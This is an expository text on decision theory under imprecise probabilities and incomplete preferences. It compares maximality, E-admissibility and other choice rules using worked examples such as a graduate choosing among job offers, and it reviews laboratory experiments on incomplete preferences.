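The agent is sure that p₁ is at most 1/3 and that p₂ is at most 2p₁, with equality possible only when p₁ is above 0.2. It follows that g is never best. When p₁ is 0.2 or less, p₂ is less than 2p₁, so g is worth less than 0.2 and f₁ is better. When p₁ is above 0.2, g is worth at most 0.2 and f₂ is better.

Yet nothing beats g, including mixtures of f₁ and f₂. The sure 0.2 from f₁ ties with g along the part of the boundary that belongs to the set. Mixing in any proportion of f₂ breaks those ties, since f₂ is worth more than 0.2 there, but it makes the mixture worth less than g near the missing part of the boundary, where f₂ is worth less than 0.2.

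The example depends on the strict version of maximality. Under the weak version, which lets a rival tie under some functions, f₁ rules out g, because f₁ is never worth less than g and is usually worth more. But maximality and E-admissibility can still differ under the weak version when the set is open and the menu is infinite. In another of their examples, the set contains every probability above 0.2, and one option would be best only at probabilities of 0.2 or less. Each other option or mixture is worse than it at 0.2, and therefore also at probabilities slightly above 0.2, so none of them beats it.

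An example from Seidenfeld and colleagues shows what happens without convexity. Treatment T1 works if a patient does not have an allergy, and T2 works if the patient does. A treatment that works has a utility of 1. A third plan, T3, uses T2 if the day is sunny and T1 if it is cloudy, and checking the weather lowers its utility by 0.01. One expert puts the chance of the allergy at 0.4 and the chance of sun at 0.2, and the other puts them at 0.6 and 0.8. Both experts are sure that the weather has nothing to do with the allergy.

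| Plan | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| T2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| T3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Neither expert thinks T3 best, so E-admissibility excludes it if the set contains only the experts' two probability functions. Maximality permits it, because T3 is better than T2 according to Expert 1 and better than T1 according to Expert 2. Offering lotteries between T1 and T2 does not change this, since the experts' two scores for any such lottery add up to 1 and cannot both exceed 0.55. If the set also contains the average of the two functions, E-admissibility permits T3 too. Seidenfeld and colleagues count this against convexity, because under the average sunshine is evidence of the allergy, although neither expert thinks so.

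De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, turn the example into a general demand. If the weather at the South Pole is irrelevant to the condition of a patient in Brussels, it is never worth paying a fee, however small, to let that weather decide the patient's treatment. An agent who follows E-admissibility can meet this demand if every probability function in her set treats the two events as independent, but an agent who follows maximality usually can't. Suppose that one of her functions favours T1, another favours T2, and both give the weather some chance of going either way. For a small enough fee, the weather plan is better than T2 under the first function and better than T1 under the second. Neither treatment is then better than the plan under all her functions, so maximality permits it. She can avoid this for every pair of treatments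 only if all her functions give the patient's condition the same probability. De Bock and de Cooman suggest that the demand might therefore be an argument for E-admissibility.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because T3 is a fairly sensible compromise between two experts who disagree. Expert 1 favours T1 and expects clouds, and Expert 2 favours T2 and expects sun, so each thinks T3 has a 0.8 chance of delivering their own preferred treatment. Both would rather follow the weather than toss a fair coin, and the compromise is worth the 0.01.

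### The mixing axiom

Seidenfeld and colleagues build the connection with lotteries into their axioms for choice. Their mixing axiom requires that if an agent excludes an option once every mixture of the options has been added to the menu, she also excludes it from the original menu. Maximality violates this axiom because it excludes Teaching when the graduate can also choose lotteries over her offers, but permits it when she can't.

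E-admissibility satisfies it, because an option that is best under some function is still best under that function when lotteries join the menu.

Replacing binariness with mixing in De Bock's theorem about maximality gives E-admissibility. De Bock found that, for both rules, the largest set of probabilities that represents the agent is the set of all functions consistent with her exclusions.

An agent who satisfies both mixing and binariness must have a single probability function, because with any two functions, maximality and E-admissibility differ on some menu. A menu from Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, illustrates this. Bet G₁ wins $55 if a coin lands heads and loses $45 if it lands tails. Bet G₂ has the payoffs reversed, and R is to refuse both. Suppose two functions in the set put the chance of heads at 0.3 and 0.7, and utility is linear in dollars. G₁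 is worth −15 under the first and 25 under the second, and G₂ the reverse. Neither bet is better than R under both functions, so maximality permits R. But at any chance of heads, one of the bets is worth at least 5, so R is never best and E-admissibility rules it out. If the functions were closer together, we could get the same result by shrinking the $5 advantage and shifting the stakes.

De Bock and de Cooman describe a family of rules that includes both maximality and E-admissibility. The agent sorts her probability functions into groups, and she may choose an option if, for at least one group, no rival is better under every function in that group. Putting all the functions in one group gives maximality, and giving each function its own group gives E-admissibility. *Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability* (2019) shows that every choice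 function satisfying a short list of coherence axioms can be built from pairwise comparisons in a similar way. There are therefore many rules between the two, and an agent who rejects one needn't accept the other.

### What the choices reveal

Suppose we can watch which options an agent permits from as many menus as we like. If she follows E-admissibility, we can work out exactly which probability functions are in her set. Seidenfeld and colleagues give a test menu for each function. To find out whether her set contains a probability of 1/4 for state one, we offer her a sure 1/4, a bet that pays 1 in state one, and a bet that pays 1/3 in state two:

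| Probability of state one | Sure 1/4 | 1 in state one | 1/3 in state two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

If the probability of state one is 1/4, the three options tie. If it is higher, the bet on state one is worth more than the sure 1/4, and if it is lower, the bet on state two is worth more. So she permits the sure 1/4 if and only if her set contains the probability 1/4. With more states, the menu has one bet for each state, and the prizes are scaled so that all the options tie at the probability function we are testing for.

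We learn much less from the same menu about an agent who follows maximality. She permits the sure 1/4 if neither bet beats it, which happens whenever her set contains a probability of 1/4 or less and a possibly different probability of 1/4 or more.

This matters for someone who knows that a coin has the same face on both sides but not which face. Her probability for heads is either 0 or 1. *Coherent and Archimedean choice in general Banach spaces* (2020) represents this belief with a choice function that satisfies mixing. Under E-admissibility she rejects the sure 1/4, since one of the bets is bound to be better. Under maximality she permits it, just as she would if the chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, so her choices never show whether she thinks the coin might be fair.

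Maximality can fail to distinguish even two convex sets. In the three-state example, suppose we add the missing function (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) to the set. Under that function f₁, f₂ and g are all worth 0.2, so E-admissibility now permits g, but maximality gives the same verdicts as before on every menu. The added function could change a pairwise comparison only if one option led the other throughout the old set but tied with it under the new function. The functions at which two options tie form a straight line across the triangle of all probability functions, and the added point lies partway along an edge of the set. A line through that point either cuts into the set, so the lead was already negative somewhere in it, or runs along the edge, where the options already tied.

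We rarely see choices from every menu. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, work out what follows from a short list of rejections. In their example, an experiment has three possible outcomes, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. One of the agent's rejections, from a menu of three, implies that p₃ is below 0.3 or p₂ is below 0.2. Her other rejections imply that p₁ is above p₃ and that p₂ and p₃ are both above 0.1. The resulting set of probability functions is not convex, because averaging a function with p₃ below 0.3 and one with p₂ below 0.2 can give a function that meets neither condition.

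She then chooses between options worth (1, −3, 1), (1, 1, −2) and zero in the three outcomes. Zero is best only if p₂ is at least 1/4 and p₃ is at least 1/3. No function in her set meets both requirements, so E-admissibility excludes zero. Maximality permits it, because some functions meet the first requirement and others meet the second. An agent who follows maximality could not have made the rejection that began with "or" unless one of the other two options was better under every function.

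Maximality and E-admissibility agree on choices between two options, so if we have seen her choose only from pairs, we cannot tell which rule she follows. Maximality is then the cautious guess. *Lexicographic choice functions* (2017) describes it as the most conservative coherent choice function that fits a given set of pairwise choices, meaning it never excludes an option that another such function permits.

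### Levi's case against maximality

Levi's main complaint is that maximality ignores how much better one option is than another. He compares two versions of the bets on a coin, where the chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1:

| Option | Version 1: heads | Version 1: tails | Version 2: heads | Version 2: tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | 55 | −45 | 45 | −55 |
| G₂ | −45 | 55 | −55 | 45 |
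| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Refusing (R) is never best in version 1, but in version 2 it is best when the chance of heads is between 0.45 and 0.55. E-admissibility therefore excludes R in version 1 and permits it in version 2. Maximality permits all three options in both versions, since no option beats another in either. Levi shows that an option is maximal exactly when some ranking that respects the agent's preferences among the available options puts it first. For the graduate, the ranking Teaching, Law, Conservatory, Administration is enough to make Teaching maximal, although none of her functions or weightings produces that ranking.

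The complaint is fair for these menus, but adding a fair lottery between G₁ and G₂ recovers the lost information. In version 1 the lottery is worth 5 whatever happens, so maximality excludes R. In version 2 it is worth −5, and R beats it.

Levi supports the principle behind this complaint with an analogy to belief. Just as we should not judge a proposition true if we have ruled out that it could be true, we should not judge an option acceptable if we have ruled out every function under which it is best. Levi once allowed maximality in certain special cases, but gave this up after criticism from Seidenfeld.

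The principle is easiest to defend for someone with what Levi calls an imprecise probability, meaning a definite one that she cannot identify. Whatever that probability is, one of the bets in version 1 is better than refusing, so refusing is certainly a mistake by her own standards. A graduate who is sure that one weighting of music and income is right for her, and has not yet found it, should turn down Teaching for the same reason. But Levi also applies the principle to indeterminate probabilities, where the agent recognises several functions as permissible and none is the correct one. This is harder to defend, because a graduate with no single correct weighting has no hidden preference that she would violate by teaching.

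It is also not always wrong to pass over a better option when you don't know which option it is. Suppose the person with the two-headed or two-tailed coin can bet on heads and win 1, bet on tails and win 1, or take a sure 0.9. One of the bets is certain to pay more than 0.9, but she doesn't know which. If her set contains only the probabilities 0 and 1 for heads, E-admissibility forbids taking the sure 0.9 and permits either bet. Most people would think it should do the reverse.

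Levi avoids this result by requiring the set to be convex, so that it contains a probability of 1/2, under which the sure 0.9 is best. But when the set is convex and closed, an option is never best exactly when some mixture beats it. The case against Teaching is then that a lottery over Law and Conservatory would be better, and we have to ask whether she can have that lottery and whether it matters if she can't.

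### Bradley's case against E-admissibility

Bradley objects that E-admissibility violates gamma, the condition that an option permitted on each of two menus is permitted when we combine them. He imagines a coin of unknown bias and a choice between betting on heads, betting on tails and not betting, where a winning bet gains £10 and a losing one costs £5. E-admissibility permits not betting when only one of the bets is available, but excludes it when both are. Likewise, the graduate would have to stop considering Teaching once Law and Conservatory were both open to her, even though neither alone makes it unacceptable.

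He also thinks E-admissibility brings little in return for this. It is attractive because it is more selective than maximality, which he finds too permissive. But it still permits the almost worthless bet in his example, a bet on ten heads in a row that pays a penny more than a bet on heads in a single toss. The ten-toss bet is best if the coin always lands heads, so it is E-admissible.

Levi accepts that E-admissibility violates gamma and denies that this is a fault. Refusing is reasonable against G₁ for someone who uses a chance of heads of 0.45 or less, and against G₂ for someone who uses 0.55 or more. Nobody can use both in one decision, so the two permissions don't add up to a third. Levi adds that choosing an E-admissible option does not commit the agent to thinking it optimal, only to its being optimal under one of the functions she has not ruled out. (He lets her narrow the E-admissible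 options further by other standards, such as security.)

Both are right, given what they mean by "permitted". If an option is permitted when the agent prefers no available option to it, gamma has to hold. If it is permitted when she could settle her values or beliefs in a way that makes it best, gamma should fail, because she would have to settle them differently to justify Teaching against Law than to justify it against Conservatory. Bradley regards maximality only as a necessary condition on rational choice, which suits the first, weaker sense. He can say that her preferences don't rule out Teaching without saying that it is a good choice.

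### Is the lottery on the menu?

Walley thought it reasonable to assume that menus contain all mixtures of their options. The dispute would then hardly matter for convex sets, since by Walley's theorem both rules would exclude Teaching. Levi replies that such menus are the exception. If every mixture were always available, nobody could face a choice between just two options, and the theory that infers preferences from such choices would have no basis.

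That last worry seems misplaced. A mixture of x and y scores higher than x under a function only if y does, so adding mixtures to a pair never changes whether x or y is permitted. We can therefore still infer preferences from choices between pairs, even if people can always randomize.

Whether mixtures are available in practice depends on the case. The graduate can toss a coin before Friday, provided that both offers stay open and she will act on the result. The second condition may not hold, because if the coin comes up for Law, she has no preference between the jobs that would keep her from taking Teaching instead. She may also dislike leaving her career to chance, in which case the lottery's value to her is not the average of the two jobs' values, and it might not beat Teaching. Other people may not be allowed to use lotteries. A doctor may have no authority to randomise a patient's treatment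 outside a trial, and few courts would let a judge draw lots between two remedies.

In those cases the mixing axiom requires an agent to reject an option because of a lottery that she cannot choose. Bradley finds this odd, because it is unclear why an option's failure on a larger menu should count against it when the agent is choosing from a smaller one. A supporter of the axiom can answer that the lottery only reveals a flaw the option already has. On every weighting of music and income, Teaching is at least a point worse than some other offer, whether or not the graduate has a coin. This is a good reply if the graduate expects to settle on a weighting eventually, because whichever one she reaches, she will wish she had taken another job. It has much less force if she expects to remain undecided, or for a judge who may not draw lots and sees no right way to weigh the two parties' claims.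 Such a judge can reasonably prefer a compromise that is tolerable on both views to a remedy that is excellent on one and poor on the other.

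## Detecting such preferences in people's choices

Suppose the graduate can choose only between Law and Conservatory, and she takes Law. If we knew she could rank every pair of jobs, we could infer that she considers Law at least as good as Conservatory. Without that assumption the inference fails, as Danan (2005) points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*. She may prefer Law, she may be indifferent, or she may be unable to compare the two but had to take one by Friday.

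Asking someone to make the same choice again doesn't settle whether their preferences are incomplete. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people often choose differently when they face the same risky choice twice, and that researchers often interpret this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. But someone with a complete ranking who sometimes makes mistakes would also switch, and so would someone who is indifferent. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) includes a 1959 passage in which Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak considered treating every inconsistency as indifference. They expected that they would then find indifference almost everywhere. By that method, a graduate who chose Law over Conservatory, Conservatory over Law+, and Law+ over Law would count as indifferent among all three, and so as indifferent to whether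 the law firm gave her a raise.

### Comparing choices across menus

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that we can often tell indifference from an inability to compare options if we know every option a person permits from each menu, not only the one she takes. Here are the permitted sets of two graduates, one who cannot compare Law with Conservatory and one who is indifferent between them.

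| Menu | Cannot compare | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Conservatory | both | both |
| Law, Law+ | Law+ | Law+ |
| Law+, Conservatory | both | Law+ |
| Law, Law+, Conservatory | Law+, Conservatory | Law+ |

Economists usually require choices to satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, which amounts to alpha and beta together. The first graduate's choices violate it, because adding Law+ to her options removes Law from her permitted set but leaves Conservatory in it.

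Eliaz and Ok replace it with a weaker axiom of "non-inferiority". An agent may exclude an option y from a menu A only if C(A) contains some x such that she never permits y from any menu containing x. The first graduate satisfies this axiom because she excludes Law from the menu of three and never permits Law when Law+ is available.

On finite menus, this one axiom is equivalent to alpha, gamma and Aizerman's condition together. To derive alpha, suppose x is in C(A) and a smaller menu B still contains x. Everything in C(B) is also in A, and the agent permits x from A, so the axiom puts x in C(B). Gamma and Aizerman's condition follow just as quickly. Conversely, the maximality rule satisfies the axiom, because some permitted option beats any option the rule excludes, and the rule never permits the beaten option from a menu that contains the one that beats it. So a person who satisfies the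 axiom chooses as if she applied the maximality rule to a set of rankings.

The violation of beta also shows that the first graduate was not indifferent, since an indifferent graduate would have dropped both offers. But outside the laboratory we usually see only a single choice, such as a job accepted or a product bought, rather than the whole permitted set, so experimenters have had to find other signs that a person cannot rank her options.

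### Paying to postpone

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let people delay a decision at a small cost. Subjects choosing between a risky lottery and a sum of cash could commit to the lottery with slightly better prizes, commit to slightly more cash, or wait a week and then choose between the unimproved versions. An indifferent person should take one of the improvements, and so should a person with a settled ranking, who already knows what she would choose in a week. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore counted subjects as undecided if they preferred waiting to both improved options, and concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

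A person with complete preferences could still have reasons to wait. She may expect her ranking to change during the week, or she may like to keep her options open. Careless subjects could also give up an improvement by mistake, although they would have to do so twice to count as undecided.

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, offered people headsets instead of lotteries. The five models had similar prices and different strengths, and each subject saw all 26 menus of two or more. One group had to choose from every menu, while another could answer "I'm not choosing now". If the experimenters later drew a deferred menu for payment, the subject had to choose from it and lost £1 in the first experiment or 50p in the second. Changing an earlier choice cost more than deferring. Of the 154 subjects who could defer, 35 percent did so at least once.

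Among the 128 subjects who had to choose, 57 percent made choices that fit a single ranking, compared with 71 percent of those who could defer. Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that forcing undecided people to choose produces some of the inconsistency that other experiments find. But subjects who could defer made fewer choices, so they had fewer chances to contradict themselves. When the experimenters simulated subjects who picked at random from the same menus, almost none of those forced to choose were consistent, compared with about 10 percent of those who could defer. Subtracting these rates leaves 57 percent for the forced group and 61 percent for the group that could defer, so the smaller number of choices may explain much of the gap.

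Answers to a personality questionnaire are better evidence. Among subjects who had to choose, 47 percent of the most indecisive third were consistent, compared with 70 percent of the most decisive third. Both groups chose from the same menus, so the number of choices does not explain this gap.

In the first experiment, subjects could try the headsets before their final choice, so a person with complete preferences might have deferred to learn more. The second experiment removed that reason, and subjects deferred about as often. Someone who expected to change her mind could still have deferred in either experiment.

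### Saying "I don't know"

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let 639 people say explicitly that they could not rank two gambles. The gambles paid different amounts depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For each pair, a subject could rank either gamble higher, rank them the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. Nielsen and Rigotti used the answers to estimate each person's preferences, leaving out the pairs she could not rank, and paid her according to what the estimate implied about a choice she had not faced.

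Thirty-nine percent of subjects answered "I don't know" at least once, but this answer was given in only about 3 percent of all comparisons. Subjects seem to have understood how it differs from indifference. When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93 percent ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 percent said they did not know. They also tended to report indifference when two gambles were similar and to say they did not know when the gambles were far apart.

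The subjects' doubts were mostly about their own tastes. When the experimenters replaced the word of the day with an event of known probability, 37 percent of subjects still answered "I don't know" at least once. A representor for these subjects needs several utility functions more than several probability functions.

The same people also had to choose from every pair without the option of expressing doubt, and in 14 percent of cases they reversed a strict ranking they had reported in the other part. If we count each reversal as hidden incompleteness, 98 percent of subjects have incomplete preferences. That figure is hard to trust, because a person with complete preferences who slips on one question in twenty has a 90 percent chance of at least one reversal in 45 questions. Slips were common, since subjects ranked a gamble that paid more whatever happened higher only 89 percent of the time.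 Nielsen and Rigotti argue more convincingly that the pairs with the most reversals were also the pairs that other subjects most often could not rank (the correlation was about 0.8). Even so, noise is also likely to be greatest where two gambles are hard to compare.

The 39 percent figure is more secure, because if those answers had been random slips, subjects would have said "I don't know" about identical gambles too. But subjects had no strict financial incentive to admit doubt. Those who preferred a mixture of two gambles to either one also had no way to say so, and might have answered "I don't know" instead.

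### Leaving it to a coin

A person who cannot rank two options may be glad to let a coin decide. This is hard to use as a test for incomplete preferences, because some people with complete preferences like mixtures for their own sake. Such preferences are called convex, meaning that if two options are each at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of them.

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, asked people to choose repeatedly between a bet with unknown chances and a lottery for the same prize, whose known chance of winning rose from one choice to the next. Subjects could also leave the decision to a random device. An indifferent person might do so at one chance of winning, but should take the lottery at any higher chance. About half the subjects used the device more than once, so small improvements to the lottery did not settle their choice.

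To find out who liked randomising, Cettolin and Riedl ran a second experiment in which they charged a small amount for using the device. Of the people who had used it repeatedly, about half never paid and about a third always did. Cettolin and Riedl concluded that the first group had incomplete preferences of Bewley's type and that the second group liked randomising. However, a person who likes randomising only a little might also refuse to pay.

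Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, found a way to exclude convex preferences without charging for the coin. They showed 218 students pairs of shapes and let them bet on which was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. For the bet on each shape, a student reported how high a lottery's chance of winning had to be for her to switch from the bet to the lottery. She could also report a range of chances within which a fair coin would decide between the two.

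Suppose she reports a range from 0.45 to 0.55 for both shapes. Offered a lottery with a 0.55 chance of winning, she chooses to toss a coin between the lottery and the bet on the left shape. If her preferences are complete, this coin toss must be at least as good for her as the lottery, and so must a coin toss between the lottery and the bet on the right shape. If her preferences are also convex, an even mixture of the two coin tosses must be at least as good as the lottery. That mixture gives her each bet with chance 1/4 and the lottery with chance 1/2. Exactly one bet wins, so her overall chance of winning is 1/4 + 1/2 × 0.55 = 0.525. She would therefore have to consider a 0.525 chance of the prize at least as good as a 0.55 chance.

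A student with incomplete preferences avoids the contradiction at the first step, because her choice of the coin toss shows only that she does not prefer the lottery to it. The toss is maximal for her but not optimal.

Students reported at least one range in 41 percent of rounds. In 43 percent of those rounds, their answers were inconsistent with every complete and convex preference that satisfies a weak form of transitivity. Seventy-three percent of students gave such inconsistent answers in at least one of the twelve rounds, and 42 percent did so in three or more.

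Mistakes cannot explain all of this. Only 114 students bet correctly in all three of the rounds that Halevy and colleagues included as easy checks, and 62 percent of them still gave inconsistent answers at least once in the other nine rounds. Students also gave inconsistent answers more often when the shapes had more dimensions to compare. They identified the larger of two rectangles about as often as the larger of two squares with the same areas (55 and 58 percent), but they were inconsistent with convex preferences in 28 percent of rounds with the rectangles and 19 percent with the squares. For the squares, half of the students put the chances at 0.5 each, as an indifferent person would.

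A set of probability functions fits these answers fairly well. If a student gives a probability between a and b that the left shape is larger, her range for the right shape should run from 1 − b to 1 − a, so the four end points should average 0.5. In 51 percent of the rounds with a range, the average was between 0.49 and 0.51. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a student who centres both ranges on 0.5 out of habit would pass the same test.

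Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, also found little evidence that people prefer mixing. Fewer than 15 percent of observations in the experiment were consistent with convex preferences.

### Testing the rule itself

These experiments test completeness, but a person can have incomplete preferences and choose by a rule other than maximality. Most of the people who deferred when choosing between headsets were best fitted by a model in which a person chooses an option only if it is optimal and otherwise defers. Costa-Gomes and colleagues could not test maximality, because their subjects picked one headset or none.

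Gerasimou (2021), in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, let people choose several options at once. Each of the 282 subjects saw 50 menus, each offering two to four of six pairs of £10 gift cards, and could tick as many pairs as she liked. The experimenter then drew one menu for payment. A subject who had ticked some but not all of its pairs took home one of the ticked pairs and kept a cash endowment of £2.40. Switching to an unticked pair cost her half the cash. If she had ticked every pair, a random draw decided which one she got. Half the subjects could also defer choosing at a cost of 30p.

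Gerasimou compared each subject's answers with three models: utility maximisation, maximality (under the name "undominated choice"), and the model in which people defer when no option is optimal. In the latest figures, from Gerasimou (2026), *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, one of the three models fits about 55 percent of subjects well. Utility maximisation is the best fit for 33 percent, and the two models with incomplete preferences together are the best fit for 22 percent, so maximality accounts for at most about a fifth of the sample. Many of the subjects with incomplete preferences were indifferent between some pairs of options and unable to compare others, the distinction Eliaz and Ok drew.

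The fit is approximate, since hardly anyone was perfectly consistent over 50 menus. Every group therefore includes noisy choosers, and some may be in the wrong group. Someone who likes leaving things to chance could tick everything, and Gerasimou interprets the behaviour of a further 10 percent of subjects as either a taste for randomising or a habit of accepting whatever is good enough. Under the payment scheme, ticking an extra pair also costs a subject nothing as long as she leaves one unticked, so she might tick a pair she thinks is worse in case she changes her mind. Her ticks would then overstate what she permits.

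This tests maximality directly but does not compare it with E-admissibility, which Gerasimou did not include among the models. The experiments with pairs of gambles cannot separate the two rules either. A test that could would need a menu of at least three options, such as two opposite bets for the same prize and a sure payment of slightly less than half of it. A subject with a wide range of probabilities who ticks the sure payment, and does so again when there is a cost to ticking options she would not take, would be following maximality, not E-admissibility.

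The case for a set of functions is weaker than the case for incompleteness. Unanimous preference is always transitive, but *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports both incomplete and intransitive preferences in the same experimental data. If the intransitive choices are more than mistakes, explaining some people's choices requires a theory that gives up both completeness and transitivity. Such a theory is possible in principle, but nobody has yet developed one in the form that expected utility takes, or tested one against data.

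## Rules that pick more narrowly from the same set

Maximality leaves the graduate with three jobs to choose from, and E-admissibility leaves her with two. Several other rules usually narrow the choice to one by comparing scores across the two columns, for example by treating Law's 10 under u₁ as more than Conservatory's 9 under u₂. Maximality and E-admissibility compare scores only within a column.

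### Worst cases, best cases and regrets

Interval dominance also compares scores across utility functions, but it is more lenient than maximality. It excludes an option only if the option's highest score is below some rival's lowest score. Teaching has the best lowest score, 5, and every offer scores at least 5 under some function, so the rule keeps all four. Conservatory scores higher than Administration under each function, but the rule keeps Administration because its highest score, 8 under u₂, is above Conservatory's lowest, 3 under u₁.

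Worst-case choice, which statisticians call Γ-maximin, permits only the options whose lowest score is highest. The lowest scores are 2 for Law, 3 for Conservatory, 5 for Teaching and 2 for Administration, so the rule permits only Teaching.

The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of each option's lowest and highest scores. The weight on the lowest score, α, measures the chooser's pessimism. Law is then worth 10 − 8α, Conservatory 9 − 6α, Teaching 5 and Administration 8 − 6α. She takes Law if α is below 1/2, Conservatory if α is between 1/2 and 2/3, and Teaching if α is above 2/3. She can therefore reach any job that maximality permits by setting α.

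Minimax regret picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best option under the same function is smallest. Law falls at most 7 short (under u₂), Conservatory 7 (under u₁), Teaching 5 and Administration 8, so this rule also recommends Teaching. Averaging the two functions permits Law and Conservatory, which tie for the highest average, 6.

### Scores without a common scale

Doubling every u₁ score, or adding a constant to them all, leaves u₁ representing the same preferences. It should not affect which job she may take, but it does under most of these rules:

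| Rule | Original scores | u₁ doubled | 5.5 added to u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Law, Conservatory, Teaching | the same | the same |
| Interval dominance | all four | all four | Law, Conservatory, Teaching |
| Worst-case choice | Teaching | Conservatory | Conservatory |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.6 | Conservatory | Law | Conservatory |
| Minimax regret | Teaching | Law | Teaching |
| Averaging | Law, Conservatory | Law | Law, Conservatory |

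Doubling u₁ moves worst-case choice to the musical job and minimax regret to the legal one. Worst-case choice depends on low scores, so scaling up u₁ gives u₂ more influence, whereas regret depends on large gaps, so the same change gives u₁ more influence. Regret and averaging use only differences within each function, so adding a constant does not affect them, but they need the two functions to share a unit. The other three rules compare levels, so they also need a shared zero.

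We could fix the scale by convention, giving the best offer on the menu 1 and the worst 0 under each function. Conservatory's average is then 0.56 and Law's is 0.5, so averaging permits only Conservatory. But if Administration withdraws, Conservatory becomes the worst offer under u₁, both averages are 0.5, and the rule permits Law too. Whether the rule permits Law therefore depends on an offer she would never take. Fixing the scale by outcomes that are not on the menu avoids this, but then she has to decide that one unit on u₁ matters as much as one unit on u₂. That amounts to deciding how much music should count, which she has not done.

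### What each rule gives up on a common scale

This objection does not apply when only beliefs are unsettled, because one utility function then scores every outcome. Statisticians and economists developed most of these rules for that setting. On the six coin bets described earlier, Troffaes finds that worst-case choice permits only option 5, the sure 2.35, which is not the best option at any probability in the range. Interval dominance permits option 6, although option 1 is better at every probability in the range. Troffaes also notes that the sets permitted by maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance shrink as beliefs become more definite, while worst-case choice usually selects a single option even in complete ignorance.

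Unlike maximality, worst-case choice explains a common pattern of preferences that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. Worst-case choice produces both preferences, because red has a chance of 1/3 and blue a lowest chance of 0, while "blue or yellow" has a chance of 2/3 and "red or yellow" a lowest chance of 1/3.

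*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) applies the rule to prices. If the chance of drawing red from an urn could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, a bet that pays 100 is worth 30 whichever colour it is on, compared with 50 for the same bet on an urn known to be half red. Averaging cannot produce the choices Ellsberg described. Maximality permits them, but it equally permits their opposites, so it doesn't explain why so many people make them.

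But worst-case choice ignores everything between the extremes. Seamus Bradley gives the example of two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One pays £1 if a single toss lands heads, and the other pays £1 if ten tosses in a row do. Both have a lowest expected value of nothing and a highest of £1, so worst-case choice permits both, and so does the Hurwicz rule at every α, although the ten-toss bet is never the better one. If the ten-toss bet pays a penny extra whatever happens, its lowest expected value is 1p, and worst-case choice requires the chooser to take it. The single-toss bet is still worth more unless the chance of heads is below about 0.01 or above about 0.999. Minimax regret handles this case well. It picks the single-toss bet, which is worth at most 1p less than the ten-toss bet, while the ten-toss bet can be worth 69p less than the single-toss bet.

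Worst-case choice also violates independence, as Bradley's bets with a coin and a die showed. The graduate can violate it too. Suppose her scores share a common scale and only Law and Teaching are open. She takes Teaching, whose lowest score is 5 against Law's 2. Now suppose she must name one of the two before a fair coin is tossed. On heads she goes to the conservatory whatever she named, and on tails she gets the job she named. Naming Law has expected utilities of 6.5 and 5.5, and naming Teaching has 4 and 7, so under worst-case choice she names Law. But her answer matters only on tails, when she faces the original choice between Law and Teaching. A defender can reply that the chance of Conservatory insures her against Law's weakness in music. It does before the toss, but not after the coin lands tails.

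Minimax regret violates alpha, the condition that removing other options never makes a permitted option impermissible. It recommends Teaching from all four offers. But if Law and Teaching were the only offers, it would recommend Law, which would fall at most 3 short of the better offer, while Teaching could fall 5 short. It would also recommend Conservatory if the only offers were Conservatory and Teaching. Bradley finds the same pattern in his example of betting on heads, betting on tails or not betting. The regret rule recommends betting when only one of the bets is available, but not betting when both are.

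*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) shows that a new option can also reverse the rule's ranking of two old ones. An investor compares stocks under three economic scenarios. One stock pays 49, 70 or 2 and is at most 26 below the best payoff available in each scenario. Another pays 22, 76 or 25 and is at most 27 below, so the investor buys the first. Then a stock appears that pays 100 in the second scenario and 0 in the other two. The first stock is now up to 30 below the best payoff and the second is still at most 27 below, so the investor buys the second instead.

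Bradley says the regret rule never permits an option that another beats. This is true if "beats" means better under every member of the set, but not always if it means never worse and sometimes better. Suppose three bets pay (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 9) on heads and tails, and the coin may have any bias. Each bet's expected payoff can fall 10 short of the best available, so the rule permits all three. Yet the second bet has a higher expected payoff than the third unless the coin is certain to land heads, in which case they are equal.

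Averaging avoids these failures, but its verdict depends on how we list the members of the set. If we give Denœux's three scenarios equal weight, the second stock averages 41 and the first 40.3. If we split the first scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars, the first stock wins by 42.5 to 36.25. The verdict also changes for the graduate if we add a third function, three parts u₁ to one part u₂, to her representor. None of her preferences changes, but Law now averages 6.7 and Conservatory 5.5. We could instead weight the members by how plausible each one is, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this replaces the set with a single function, which leaves no incomparable options.

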